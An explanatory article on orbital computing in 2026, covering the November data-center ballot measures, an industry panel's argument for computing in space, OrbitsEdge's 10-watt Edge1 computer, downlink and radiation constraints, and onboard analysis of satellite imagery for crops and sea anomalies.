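# Computing in orbit as an answer to opposition to data centers on the ground (2026)

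## The November 2026 votes and the satellite industry's response

Orbital computing means processing data on board a spacecraft. The term covers small circuit boards that run on a few watts and help a satellite interpret its own pictures. It also covers planned fleets of satellites that would do the work of a large data center for customers on Earth. Nearly all of these machines fly, or would fly, in low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground.

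On November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of American towns and counties backed limits on data centers. Fifteen days later, satellite executives at a trade show in New Orleans discussed what the result meant for their industry. They argued that restrictions on the ground make it more sensible to put some computing in orbit. The strength of that argument depends on exactly what the voters restricted and on how large a computer can run on a satellite.

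A ground data center is a building full of servers and the storage, networking, power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. This roughly follows the definition in *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a running list by Ballotpedia, the nonprofit that tracks American elections. Warehouse-sized data centers are called "hyperscale", and demand for AI has driven much of their construction. AI companies use them for training, which means building a model from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers.

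### What voters decided on November 3

Forty-one local measures about data centers appeared on ballots in ten states. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) found that voters had favored limits in 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restrict data centers or state opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped a data center or declared support for one.

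| Result | Kind of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved | Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Zoning rules for unincorporated land | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Approved | Popular vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
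| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers who want tax incentives | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Defeated | Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Defeated | Rezoning of land for industrial use | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Defeated | Data centers as an approved use of a site | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
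| Defeated | Terms for a village's talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |

Nine of the 40 measures have no legal force, including all seven in Illinois. No Illinois community therefore changed its law that day, although the state has more than 200 data centers in operation, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Of the 31 binding results, 20 came from Ohio. Press accounts tended to simplify the results. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, wrote that voters across ten states backed restrictions, but voters did so in only nine. North Dakota's only measure was in Harwood, where voters opposed restrictions.

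The Ohio bans are the most useful for a comparison with satellites because several of them set a specific power limit. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury now prohibit data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026) reported that Trenton does too, and that a residents' group there gathered signatures for a charter amendment with the same threshold. Trapnell lists five more Ohio communities with outright bans, while Bonatesta lists three, probably because Bonatesta classifies bans with narrow exceptions as "partial".

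Twenty-five megawatts is about what 20,000 American homes draw on average. That is a lot for a single building but very little for an AI campus. In Janesville, Wisconsin, the developer Viridian Partners proposed an $8 billion campus of 11 buildings and 800 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia, or about 73 megawatts per building. A town with a 25-megawatt limit could still admit a modest server building for a hospital group or a bank, but not even one average building from the Janesville proposal.

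Grove City's Issue 28 is a softer measure that requires voter approval for any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. It covers other large developments as well as data centers, and it adds enforceable standards for their effect on the community. Janesville's measure applies only to the site of a former General Motors plant, where any project costing more than $450 million now needs a popular vote. The Viridian proposal would cost almost eighteen times that much.

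Wilmington residents petitioned against the rezoning of four parcels of land for a $6 billion data center. Roughly 80% of voters rejected all four rezonings, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

Each of these decisions covered only one town, village or county's own land, so a developer whom Piqua turns away can apply in the next county. A statewide rule would prevent that. Ohio campaigners have drafted a constitutional amendment against data centers above 25 megawatts. The state's attorney general cleared it for signature gathering in March 2026, but it did not reach the November ballot, and they are now aiming for 2027. The election went well for their cause, but Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout has created a problem for the petition, because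 Ohio sets the number of signatures required as a share of the votes in the last race for governor.

### Harwood, Clarksville and the votes still to come

Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, voted 325 to 105 against its measure. The proposal would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings from the city before any large industrial project could be approved. It would not have affected the data center that the Texas company Applied Digital was already building there. A voter could dislike data centers and still vote no, so headlines that presented the result as a vote in favor of data centers were too simple. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the measure because he thought it could affect other businesses and would cost too much for a city of Harwood's size (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).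 The measure's backers blame the campaign against it for the defeat (Minot Daily News, 2026, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*).

The industry won a second vote on December 1 in Clarksville, Arkansas. The city council had authorized bonds for Serverfarm's data center, up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements and up to $5 billion for land, and residents had collected enough signatures to force a referendum on both. Platt (2026) reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters upheld the bonds. Again, the result was not a full verdict on data centers. McCauley (2026) had pointed out before the vote, in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, that the question concerned the financing and did not settle whether anyone would build. Work on the site had started earlier in the year, and builders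 in Harwood had also broken ground long before the vote there, so neither town was voting on an undeveloped site.

In mid-November, McCauley's tally for the year was 46 of 47 measures in favor of limits. The two in Clarksville bring it to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium that would apply to data centers as small as 2,500 square feet, a tenth of the size town officials first had in mind. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on a ban with a 25-megawatt threshold, the same as in Ohio. More than 700 residents signed the petition behind the Mandan vote after the developer Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). Mandan is a clearer test of opinion than Harwood or Clarksville because Stark Power has not begun construction and still needs the city's approval.

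### Why people voted this way

Trapnell reports worries about water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. Betz lists energy bills, land use and local control. The last of these, a complaint about procedure, seems to have done as much as any physical nuisance to start the fight in Harwood. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, the software developer who championed the Harwood measure, says residents heard of the project about three weeks before construction began. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, also reports Swartz's worry about noise, with an elementary school within a mile or so of the campus.

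National polls also show opposition to data centers, though by smaller margins than the ballot results. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published in May, reported that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on November 23, after the election, found lower opposition. Gallup asked specifically about an *AI* data center, which may account for some of the gap. In Ohio, a Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new construction.

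These opinions may still change. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that views had worsened since January on the environment and energy costs, among other things, but that many people were unsure or unfamiliar with data centers. The polls are probably a better guide to national opinion than the ballot result of 40 out of 41. Questions about data centers tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so the places that voted were not a random sample.

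A satellite avoids nearly all of these complaints. It draws power from its own solar panels, uses none of the town's water, occupies no farmland and makes no noise neighbors can hear. But building in another, more willing town also resolves most of the complaints for the people who voted no. Electricity bills are the exception, because neighboring towns often share a grid and its costs. So the votes strengthen the case for orbit only to the extent that willing towns run short, or that power runs short everywhere.

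### The panel in New Orleans

The satellite industry responded on November 18 in a panel at Broadband Nation Expo, a trade event that shared its program with one on data centers. The panelists were Rick Ward, who founded the Central Florida startup OrbitsEdge and is its chief technology officer; Tom Stroup, who heads the Satellite Industry Association; and Grant Kirkwood, chief executive of the San Francisco company Contrivian. The arguments that follow are Ward's, as Saxena (2026) reported them in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*. Ward has a commercial interest in computing in orbit because OrbitsEdge develops small computers for other companies to carry on their satellites.

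Ward began by arguing that a data center may be worth a great deal to the country but brings only modest value to the town that hosts it, which makes it hard to win local support. A data center in orbit has no host town to persuade.

As a description of the politics, this fits the results fairly well, though developers would dispute the word "modest". Applied Digital's Nick Phillips told Rogelberg that the company chose Harwood partly for the chance to bring jobs and economic benefits, and Trapnell mentions property tax and new infrastructure among the usual gains. Even if Ward is right about the size of the local benefit, increasing it would be cheaper than moving data centers to orbit, and companies are already trying to do so. Rogelberg describes AI firms, including OpenAI, that now promote their construction by promising perks for the community, and the Clarksville deal includes a payment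 in place of taxes. If a developer can win over a town with money, the mismatch between local burdens and national benefits makes building on the ground more expensive, and computing in orbit has to cost less than that to compete.

The other half of Ward's argument concerns electricity. A company can build a data center in about two years, Ward said, while two nuclear reactors took close to 20. Saxena gives the example of the two new reactors at Georgia Power's Plant Vogtle, which took 15 years and $36.8 billion before entering service in 2024. In the meantime, data centers depend on gas turbines and large solar arrays, and their demand for electricity keeps growing.

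This is the stronger half, since a shortage of power would affect willing towns as well as hostile ones. But it relies on a comparison with nuclear reactors, which are about the slowest power source to build, and builders avoid that wait by using the turbines and solar arrays that Ward mentions. The case for orbit depends on whether those faster sources will run out or become very expensive, and a reactor's construction time is little help in predicting that.

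Ward's defense of orbital computing in New Orleans was cautious. Ward conceded that it costs far more today than computing on the ground, and that builders cannot start with gigawatt data centers, so the first tasks have to be small ones that benefit from processing data on board.

### The order of events

Interest in orbital computing began before the votes, so they did not create it. The trade publication Payload reported on Edge1 in June 2025, well over a year before the votes. Edge1 is a 10-watt computer that Ward's company, OrbitsEdge, designed to ride on another company's satellite. In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, applied to the Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to one million data center satellites.

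At that point no American town had voted on the subject. The first such vote appears to have been in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on April 7, according to Katzenberger (2026) in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum*. A 66% majority there voted to require voter approval for large tax-financing districts of the kind cities use to attract data centers. By early June, five months before the November election, the trade press was debating whether computing in space was a real opportunity or more hype, and Wainscott-Sargent (2026) put that question to experts in *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?*

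Developments after the election are also hard to attribute to it. Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reported that on December 1 the chip maker Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. Vera Rubin is built around GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. The four weeks between the election and the launch were too short to redesign such a system.

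Local opposition may still have influenced the industry, since it began before the ballot measures. Harwood's council rezoned 320 acres for Applied Digital in September 2025 amid complaints, and by the end of that year residents of Frederick County, Maryland, were pushing for a referendum on a data center zone. SpaceX could have had such disputes in mind when it filed in January. They are much less likely to have influenced Edge1, which is clearly not a substitute for a data center in Ohio. The executives claim only, in Saxena's words, that the restrictions "strengthen the case". The restrictions may well strengthen the sales pitch. Showing an effect on actual plans would require a contract or an investment from after November 3 whose backers gave the votes as a reason, and the Nvidia announcement does not meet that standard.

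### From 10 watts to a gigawatt

Talk of "computing in orbit" runs together two activities that have different customers and very different sizes.

In onboard processing, a satellite analyzes data from its own sensors and sends down only the result. This relieves a bottleneck in the downlink, the radio or laser connection to the ground. Ward told the panel that satellites collect more imagery than their radio links can send. A computer next to the camera can analyze the images and transmit a short finding, which takes a tiny fraction of the capacity. Edge1 is an example of onboard processing. It is a hosted payload, meaning equipment that one company flies on another company's satellite, using the host's power and communications.

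An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of them, that exists mainly to compute for people on Earth. A user sends a request and data up from the ground, processors in orbit do the work, and the answer comes back down. SpaceX's million satellites fit this definition.

Only the orbital data center competes directly with the buildings on the November ballots. Onboard processing reduces the work done on the ground a little, since someone might otherwise have run the same analysis in a data center there. But if Ward is right about the bottleneck, some of the imagery it handles would never have come down, so processing it in orbit doesn't reduce the load on the ground. Onboard processing may be useful to the satellite's owner, but it does very little for someone who wants fewer data centers in Ohio.

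Edge1 needs 10 watts from its host, about as much as an LED light bulb. Large data center campuses on the ground can need about a gigawatt (a billion watts), close to the output of one of the new Vogtle reactors.

| Power | What uses it, or where the limit lies | Equivalent in 10-watt computers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | Edge1 | 1 |
| 20 megawatts | Grove City's trigger for a popular vote | 2 million |
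| 25 megawatts | Bans in several Ohio towns; the proposed ban in Mandan | 2.5 million |
| 800 megawatts | The campus proposed for Janesville | 80 million |
| 1 gigawatt | A large campus on the ground | 100 million |

The right-hand column is only a guide to the order of magnitude, because watts measure the electricity a computer uses, and newer chips do more work per watt. But a more refined comparison would not close a gap of several million. To replace one data center just large enough to fall under the Ohio bans, OrbitsEdge would have to fly two and a half million of its computers, which would make no sense. Moving that kind of work off the ground requires a different class of satellite, with large solar arrays and racks of GPUs instead of a small board.

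Saxena lists cooling, launch cost, and the delay in sending data back and forth as obstacles to scaling up from the small machines to the large ones. They matter little at 10 watts, because the host satellite already has to shed its own heat and would be launched anyway. At 25 megawatts, each becomes a separate design problem.

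## A 10-watt computer on another company's satellite: OrbitsEdge's Edge1

Edge1 is a computer about 10 centimeters on each side. Payload's June 2025 report, *OrbitsEdge's First Mission to Space is a Shoe In*, gives its weight as just under 2 kilograms (4.4 pounds) and its speed as at least 5 trillion operations a second. Payload says computers in space typically handle millions of operations a second.

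The box contains two redundant systems, so one can keep working if the other fails. Above Space (2025), the company that agreed to take Edge1 into orbit, lists the main parts of each system: a central processor, a neural processing unit (circuits for the arithmetic of AI models), memory, storage and radiation shielding. The host satellite provides everything else. This spares OrbitsEdge the cost of building a satellite, but the host's camera and radio limit how useful Edge1 can be.

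OrbitsEdge, founded in 2018, originally planned satellites much larger than Edge1. *One Giant Leap for Edge Computing*, a 2021 brochure from the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), describes the SatFrame, a satellite that would protect an ordinary HPE server in orbit. OrbitsEdge expected to fly 30 of them and then 60 more. Ward said in MarketScale's *Not Your Father's Data Center Podcast* that the company's satellites weighed about 200 kilograms and ranged in size from a dorm-room fridge to a full-size one. Edge1 weighs a hundredth of that. Payload reports that larger models, Edge10 and Edge100, will follow, and that OrbitsEdge wants to have a place in the market by the time cheaper launches make data centers in orbit affordable.

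### Whether Edge1 has flown

Edge1 had probably not flown by mid-November 2026. Above Space announced in May 2025 that its satellite Prometheus Spark would carry the computer no earlier than the first quarter of 2026. Wall (2025), in *Off-Earth footprint*, reported plans for a launch on a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket in early 2026, most likely the same flight. A Falcon 9 that took 116 spacecraft to orbit on March 30 fits that schedule, but Prometheus Spark is not on the passenger list that the brokerage Sky Brokers published. Above Space's undated status page, *Prometheus*, mentions only one satellite in orbit, the older Prometheus Flint. In November Saxena still described OrbitsEdge as developing its computers and called Edge1 a "design". A later launch, or one under another name, is possible.

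In the best-publicized part of the planned mission, an AI agent on Edge1 would design a shoe in orbit for Syntilay, a shoe company. Syntilay would then 3D-print the design on Earth and have the shoes on sale by September 2026. According to Payload, designing a shoe in space has no technical benefit, and the point was marketing. A third partner, Copernic Space, planned to sell computing time on Edge1 through a blockchain marketplace. Its chief executive, Grant Blaisdell, told Payload that space companies struggle less with the technology than with finding a viable economic model, which may explain why the mission included the shoe project. Above Space also promised real-time processing of sensor data, which would be a much better test of Edge1's intended use.

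Other companies have already flown machines of this kind, so the doubt is about OrbitsEdge's product more than about the idea. The Australian startup Spiral Blue put its SE-1 computer on a Satellogic imaging satellite in January 2023. It planned to test cloud detection, ship detection, cropping and compression on the host's images, according to SatNews' *Spiral Blue's SE-1 computer reaches orbit* (2023). At the end of March 2026 the Belgian company EDGX launched Sterna, which shares a satellite with other experiments and uses an off-the-shelf AI chip, as the European Space Agency describes in *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite*. Sidus Space has a computer working on the satellite LizzieSat-3, according to a company release in Space Insider's *Sidus Space On-Orbit Edge Computer Now Fully Operational*. These announcements are good evidence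 that small AI computers can run in orbit, but weaker evidence of how much downlink capacity they save.

### How much a satellite can send down

A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about an hour and a half and stays within range of any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Ward described the result to MarketScale as "intermittent connectivity of variable throughputs".

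A satellite that gets ten eight-minute passes a day and transmits at 1 gigabit per second would have 4,800 seconds of contact, enough to send 4,800 gigabits, or 600 gigabytes. A real satellite would send somewhat less, because its signal is weak near the horizon.

Prometheus Flint produces far less data than that. Above Space's *Prometheus Flint* (2025) lists its output as 40 or more images a day, each covering 133 by 100 kilometers at a resolution of about 20 meters, or about 33 million pixels. At 8 bytes per pixel (a generous assumption of four color bands at two bytes each), 40 images come to about 11 gigabytes. Flint's radio is much slower than the one in the example, at up to 50 megabits per second, but at that rate ten eight-minute passes would still carry 30 gigabytes. A satellite like Flint can send home everything it photographs, so it doesn't need Edge1 to relieve a bottleneck.

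The bottleneck appears with sharper cameras, because halving the width of a pixel on the ground quadruples the number of pixels. Flint's 40 images cover about 530,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of France. A satellite that photographed the same area at 1-meter resolution would collect 400 times as much data, about 4,260 gigabytes a day, which is seven times what the 1-gigabit link can carry. With the same coverage, the link would reach its limit at a resolution of about 2.7 meters.

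The table shows how long this imaginary 1-meter satellite would need to transmit one day's work, depending on what it sends. The satellite has 80 minutes of contact a day. A tile is 512 by 512 pixels, and the day's images contain about 2 million tiles.

| What the satellite sends | Data per day | Transmission time |
|---|---|---|
| Every image, uncompressed | 4,260 gigabytes | 9.5 hours |
| Only the cloud-free parts | 1,280 gigabytes | 2.8 hours |
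| One tile in a hundred | 43 gigabytes | 6 minutes |
| 10,000 detections, each with a small picture | 0.3 gigabytes | 3 seconds |
| 10,000 detections as text | 0.001 gigabytes | 0.01 seconds |

Removing clouds is the simplest saving, but the clear parts of the pictures would still take about twice the available time. The second row assumes that clouds hide around 70% of the planet's surface at any moment, a figure HPE attributes to the US weather agency NOAA. The real saving would probably be smaller, since operators try to point their cameras at clear skies. Compressing the clear parts to half their size would almost make them fit. The big reductions require the computer to pick out the parts of a picture that matter.

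Industry claims fall within the same range. Spiral Blue's computers could increase an imaging satellite's capacity by as much as 20 times, according to the company's entry in a nanosatellite database (Kulu, in *Spiral Blue*). An editorial analysis by SatNews, *The Fractal Lab – Part II* (2026), describes a hypothetical constellation that collects 10 terabits of data per second and reduces them to 100 gigabits in orbit, and concludes that spending on ground stations would fall a hundredfold. The saving would be smaller than the hundredfold reduction in data, because ground stations have fixed costs and the computers in orbit also cost money.

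### From picture to message

The host's camera runs on the host's power, so at this stage Edge1 needs its 10 watts only to receive and store the data. Storage is a tighter constraint than power here. For example, Sidus Space's computer has 680 gigabytes of storage, according to its datasheet, *FeatherEdge 100i* (2025). That would hold about two months of Flint's images but less than four hours of the 1-meter satellite's average output. A computer on that satellite would have to process and delete images all day.

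Raw images need correction before a model can use them. The computer evens out differences in sensitivity across the sensor, lines up the color bands, and uses the satellite's position and angle to work out which piece of ground each pixel shows. At an assumed 100 operations per pixel in each band, Edge1 could in principle do the arithmetic for a full day of 1-meter images in under a minute, but moving terabytes through its small memory would take much longer.

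Next the computer cuts the images into tiles, because a neural network usually works on inputs of a fixed size. The tiles normally overlap a little, so that a ship on the border between two appears whole in at least one. Cutting takes almost no energy. A very small model can then discard cloudy tiles, which leaves much less for the main model to process.

The 10-watt limit matters when Edge1 runs the main model. A compact object detector might need 10 billion operations per tile. Edge1 would process 2 million tiles in a little over an hour at its rated speed or, more realistically, in five to six hours at a fifth of that speed. Either way, it could easily keep up with each day's pictures. A large model that needed a hundred times as many operations would take almost five days at full speed to process one day of pictures. It would make more sense to run the small model on every tile and the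 large one only on the 1% that look promising. The large model would then need about an hour at the rated speed.

A faster chip would relax this limit, but it would exceed the power budget. Sidus Space's computer uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a small AI processor rated at 100 trillion operations a second. It draws 9.3 watts when idle, typically 20 watts when working, and up to 30 watts. A host that can spare an average of 10 watts could run it for half of each orbit and switch it off for the other half. Alternatively, a host could use Sterna, which EDGX designed to adjust its consumption between 10 and 45 watts as power and temperature permit.

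After the model has run, the computer ranks the results. It might put the most confident detections first, or those a customer has marked urgent, and then send the results in that order during the next pass, so that an interrupted transmission loses only the least important items. Ranking takes very little power, but mistakes can be permanent. If the model misses a ship and the computer then deletes the picture, nobody on the ground can find the ship later with a better model. Operators can limit the damage by keeping the originals for as long as storage allows and by sending down a random sample of rejected tiles to see how often the model is wrong.

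Finally, Edge1 compresses the selected tiles and passes them to the host's radio for transmission, which runs on the host's power. The customer gets 10,000 lines of text or 20,000 tiles, depending on the question. A farmer may want a warning about one field, while an insurer may want the image behind a claim.

### Radiation and small computers

Earth's atmosphere and magnetic field protect electronics on the ground from most of the charged particles that reach a satellite. Exposure varies even among low orbits. Many imaging satellites, including Flint, pass close to the poles on every orbit. According to SatNews, the planet's magnetic field channels charged particles into the "horns" of the radiation belts there, and the satellites cross these about every 95 minutes.

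Some of the damage builds up slowly, as particles leave electric charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers. Over months or years, the transistors leak current, switch at the wrong voltage and eventually fail. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in kilorads, and Sidus Space rates its computer for 25 kilorads in low Earth orbit. The dose accumulates much more slowly at about 445 kilometers, where Flint flies, than at 2,000 kilometers. SatNews estimates that a satellite at the higher altitude could absorb 10 to 15 kilorads in less than a year, enough to ruin the fast stacked memory in data-center chips.

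A single particle can also cause trouble immediately. It may flip one bit in memory from 0 to 1, which could change a pixel's color, corrupt a number in the AI model or crash the program. More rarely, it sets off a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip. Only cutting the power stops a latch-up, which can otherwise burn out the chip.

Shielding works best against the slow damage. It stops many of the less energetic particles, but the most energetic ones pass through any thickness a satellite could carry. In heavy metals, they can also release showers of other particles. Light materials such as plastics produce fewer of these. Kulu's entry mentions polymer shielding on Spiral Blue's computers. Shielding also leaves less weight for the computer in a box that weighs under 2 kilograms.

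Error-correcting memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data, which the hardware uses to find and restore a flipped bit. The usual codes can repair only one wrong bit per block, so a good system also "scrubs" its memory, reading through all of it at regular intervals to fix single errors before a second one occurs in the same block. Voyager Technologies sells a space computer in which a separate radiation-hardened chip supports the scrubbing and helps start and configure the much faster main processor.

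Restarting the computer fixes most of the remaining faults. A watchdog timer resets it if the software stops sending a regular signal, and a current sensor can cut the power when a latch-up begins. Onboard image processing tolerates interruptions well because a crash loses only a few minutes of work, and the computer can process the same tiles again if it still has the pictures. The host satellite can also switch off a faulty hosted payload and keep flying, whereas it can't fly without the computer that steers it. If one of Edge1's two systems fails, the other can take over. The two can also check each other's results, although a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

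Software alone may not be enough to protect ordinary hardware. HPE ran unmodified computers on the International Space Station with software-based error correction, and the Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Richard Ward* presents this as the success that led OrbitsEdge to work with HPE. But SatNews reports that 11 of 20 commercial solid-state drives failed within the first year of a high-performance computing experiment on the station. It does not name the experiment, though HPE's fits the description. The two accounts could both be accurate, since processors can recover from bit flips while storage wears out. Storage may be the greater risk for Edge1, which has to hold large images until it has processed them. OrbitsEdge will need months of operation in orbit to find out.

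### Other ways around the bottleneck

The simplest alternative is to build or rent more ground stations. A satellite in a near-polar orbit comes within range of a station near the pole on almost every orbit, about 15 times a day. With stations near both poles, the 1-meter satellite could send down 1,800 gigabytes a day over about 30 passes, three times as much as before but still less than half of what it collects. With good compression, that might be nearly enough. More stations also help satellites already in orbit, where nobody can install an Edge1.

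A laser downlink could remove the bottleneck. At 10 gigabits per second, the original ten passes would carry 6,000 gigabytes, more than the satellite's daily output. But clouds block lasers, so an operator needs several stations in dry places and still depends on the weather. Air turbulence also distorts the beam, and SatNews describes the adaptive optics that correct for this as still maturing.

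Either approach delivers the whole image. Mapmakers need every tile, and so does anyone who wants to compare this year's images with last year's or train a better detector. The consultant Neely (2026), in *The orbital computing business is sending less data home (Tech Economics)*, thinks that sending only useful results is the nearest real business in orbital computing, but concedes that transmitting everything could remain the cheaper option if launch and bandwidth keep getting cheaper. That seems right for customers who want an archive. Edge1 makes more sense for customers who ask the same narrow question every day and have little use for the rest of the image.

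Relay satellites are the most serious competitor, because they reduce the wait as well as the backlog. An imaging satellite with a laser terminal can send its data to a relay without waiting for a ground station. Kepler Communications runs such a network at 2.5 gigabits per second, according to *First Orbital Data Center Nodes Reach Space* (Crosley, 2026). At that rate, the 1-meter satellite could send a full day of images in just under four hours of contact. The relay still has to get the data to the ground and serve other customers, so the bottleneck may only move to the relay. The laser terminal is also a much bigger addition to the imaging satellite than a 2-kilogram computer.

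Kepler's relay network addresses the first of these problems. According to Network World's *Space data-center news* (2026), its ten laser-linked satellites carry about 40 Nvidia Orin processors between them, so the relay can analyze the images and send down only the results. An operator who already pays for the laser link would then have little reason to carry an Edge1 as well. But the 10-watt Edge1 is still the easier purchase for an operator whose small satellite has a sharp camera, a slow radio and no room for a laser.

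## Analyzing crop images on the satellite

According to Saxena, Ward told the New Orleans panel that farmers "need the information, not necessarily the pictures". Ward is right, but farmers can get that information without a computer in orbit. AgWeb's *A New Eye In The Sky* describes how the satellite company EarthDaily designed its constellation to photograph farmland every day, and how software turns the images into alerts about where a field needs attention. Farmers have no reason to care where that software runs, so putting the computer on the satellite makes sense only if the alert arrives sooner or draws on images that would otherwise never reach the ground.

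### How a satellite detects crop stress

Chlorophyll, the green pigment in leaves, absorbs most of the red light that falls on a plant. The cell structure of the leaves strongly reflects near-infrared light, which lies just beyond red and is invisible to people. A plant that loses leaves or chlorophyll reflects more red and less near-infrared. The normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) combines the two measurements:

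NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

"NIR" and "red" are the fractions of incoming light that the ground reflects in each band. NDVI always lies between −1 and +1. NASA's school lesson *Computing Vegetation Health* gives two pairs of practice values. An area that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 6% of red light has an NDVI of 0.44 / 0.56, or about 0.79, which indicates dense green leaves. With 40% and 25%, the NDVI is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23, which is typical of sparse vegetation. NASA's *Measuring Vegetation (NDVI & EVI)* gives values of 0.1 or less for rock, sand and snow, and 0.6 to 0.8 for rainforest.

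An NDVI of 0.23 would be alarming for a cornfield in midsummer, but the same field might have that value a few weeks after planting, shortly before harvest, or under thin cloud. Analysts therefore compare each reading with the usual value for that place and time of year. In NASA's example, from August 1993, NDVI was far below its 20-year August average in the dry eastern United States and well above it in the rainy northern Great Plains. A clear drop doesn't identify the cause. Drought is a common cause, but cold weather, disease and a lack of nitrogen can also lower NDVI. If the crop lacks nitrogen, extra irrigation wastes water.

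Calculating NDVI needs no AI and hardly any computing. The United States has roughly 1.6 million square kilometers of cropland, or 16 billion pixels at a resolution of 10 meters. At three operations per pixel, mapping NDVI for all of it takes about 50 billion operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Moving this work to orbit would barely reduce the workload of a data center on the ground.

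Storing each field's history is a bigger problem for a small computer. One average value per week for each of 10 million fields, at one byte per value, would fill only about half a gigabyte, but a field average can hide a dry corner. A weekly value for every 10-meter pixel would take about 830 gigabytes, more than the 680 gigabytes of storage on Sidus Space's computer. Someone on the ground would also have to compile the history from an archive and send it to the satellite.

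New readings can be compared with old ones only if the camera measures light the same way each time. The error cancels out if both bands read 10% too high, but if only the red band does, the sparse field's NDVI falls from 0.23 to 0.19, and a healthy field may appear to be drying out. Clouds cause larger errors, which scientists usually reduce by combining 8 to 30 days of images. In a NASA map of Borneo averaged over 10 days in September 1999, parts of the island look almost bare because of heavy cloud, but the map averaged over the whole month shows forest everywhere.

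### What satellites have analyzed in orbit

The European Space Agency (ESA) began with cloud detection on its Φ-Sat-1 mission, launched in September 2020. A neural network on board identified cloudy images so that the satellite could discard them. The network used 1.8 watts and took a third of a second per run, according to *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026), and it was right 92% of the time on a test set from another satellite, Sentinel-2. Assessing the health of crops in the remaining images still requires further analysis.

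Its successor, Φsat-2, has been in orbit since August 2024 and does more than filter images. It is about the size of a large shoebox. *The ESA Φsat-2 mission* (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026) puts the budget at about 3 million euros, including the launch and a year of operations. The paper lists six onboard applications, none of which diagnoses crops. They detect clouds, compress images, draw street maps, and look for ships, fires and unusual patches of sea.

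The sea application is still relevant to farming because, like crop monitoring, it compares images with a normal state. *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2* (Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model separates sea from land, then a neural network reduces each patch of 32 by 32 pixels to 16 numbers. A statistical model then scores how far those numbers are from the values for ordinary sea. If the score is high enough, a final model labels each pixel in the patch as sea, algae, sediment or oil.

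The team had to train the models before launch, so it simulated Φsat-2 images from Sentinel-2 data. The software ran correctly in orbit, but on two real images, the models flagged large areas of normal sea, mostly as sediment. The real images had different brightness values from the simulated ones and showed finer detail.

Szywala and colleagues then retrained the models on 16 real images and tested them on 8 others. The retrained models had F1 scores of 94% to 97%, depending on the step. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that the model finds.) In the simulated tests, anomaly detection had scored 72% for algae, 60% for sediment and only 3% for oil, which the team dropped from the retrained version. The new test was easier than real use because each step received perfect input from the one before, and the team either left out pixels on unclear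 boundaries or accepted more than one answer for them. As of October 2026, the team had not yet uploaded the retrained models, so their accuracy in orbit is unknown.

CogniSAT-6, another small satellite, has analyzed fresh images using models that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed with the Irish company Ubotica. *Rapid Multi-Mission Deployment of Convolutional Neural Network and Spectral Algorithm Flight Software* (Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 30 runs in orbit of models for clouds, surface water and heat. On November 2, 2024, a few days after the disastrous floods around Valencia, Spain, one model classified 21% of an area near the city as flooded. Such an estimate would be useful to a farmer or an insurer, but its accuracy is hard to judge without an independent map of the same area.

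The same team prepared three algorithms that map vegetation by comparing the many colors in each pixel with a known plant spectrum or with the rest of the scene. In *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications*, Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues (2025) checked them on the ground with images from CogniSAT-6. In March 2025, the team was still planning to fly them on that satellite in the spring. Mapping vegetation is only the first step toward finding out whether it is sick.

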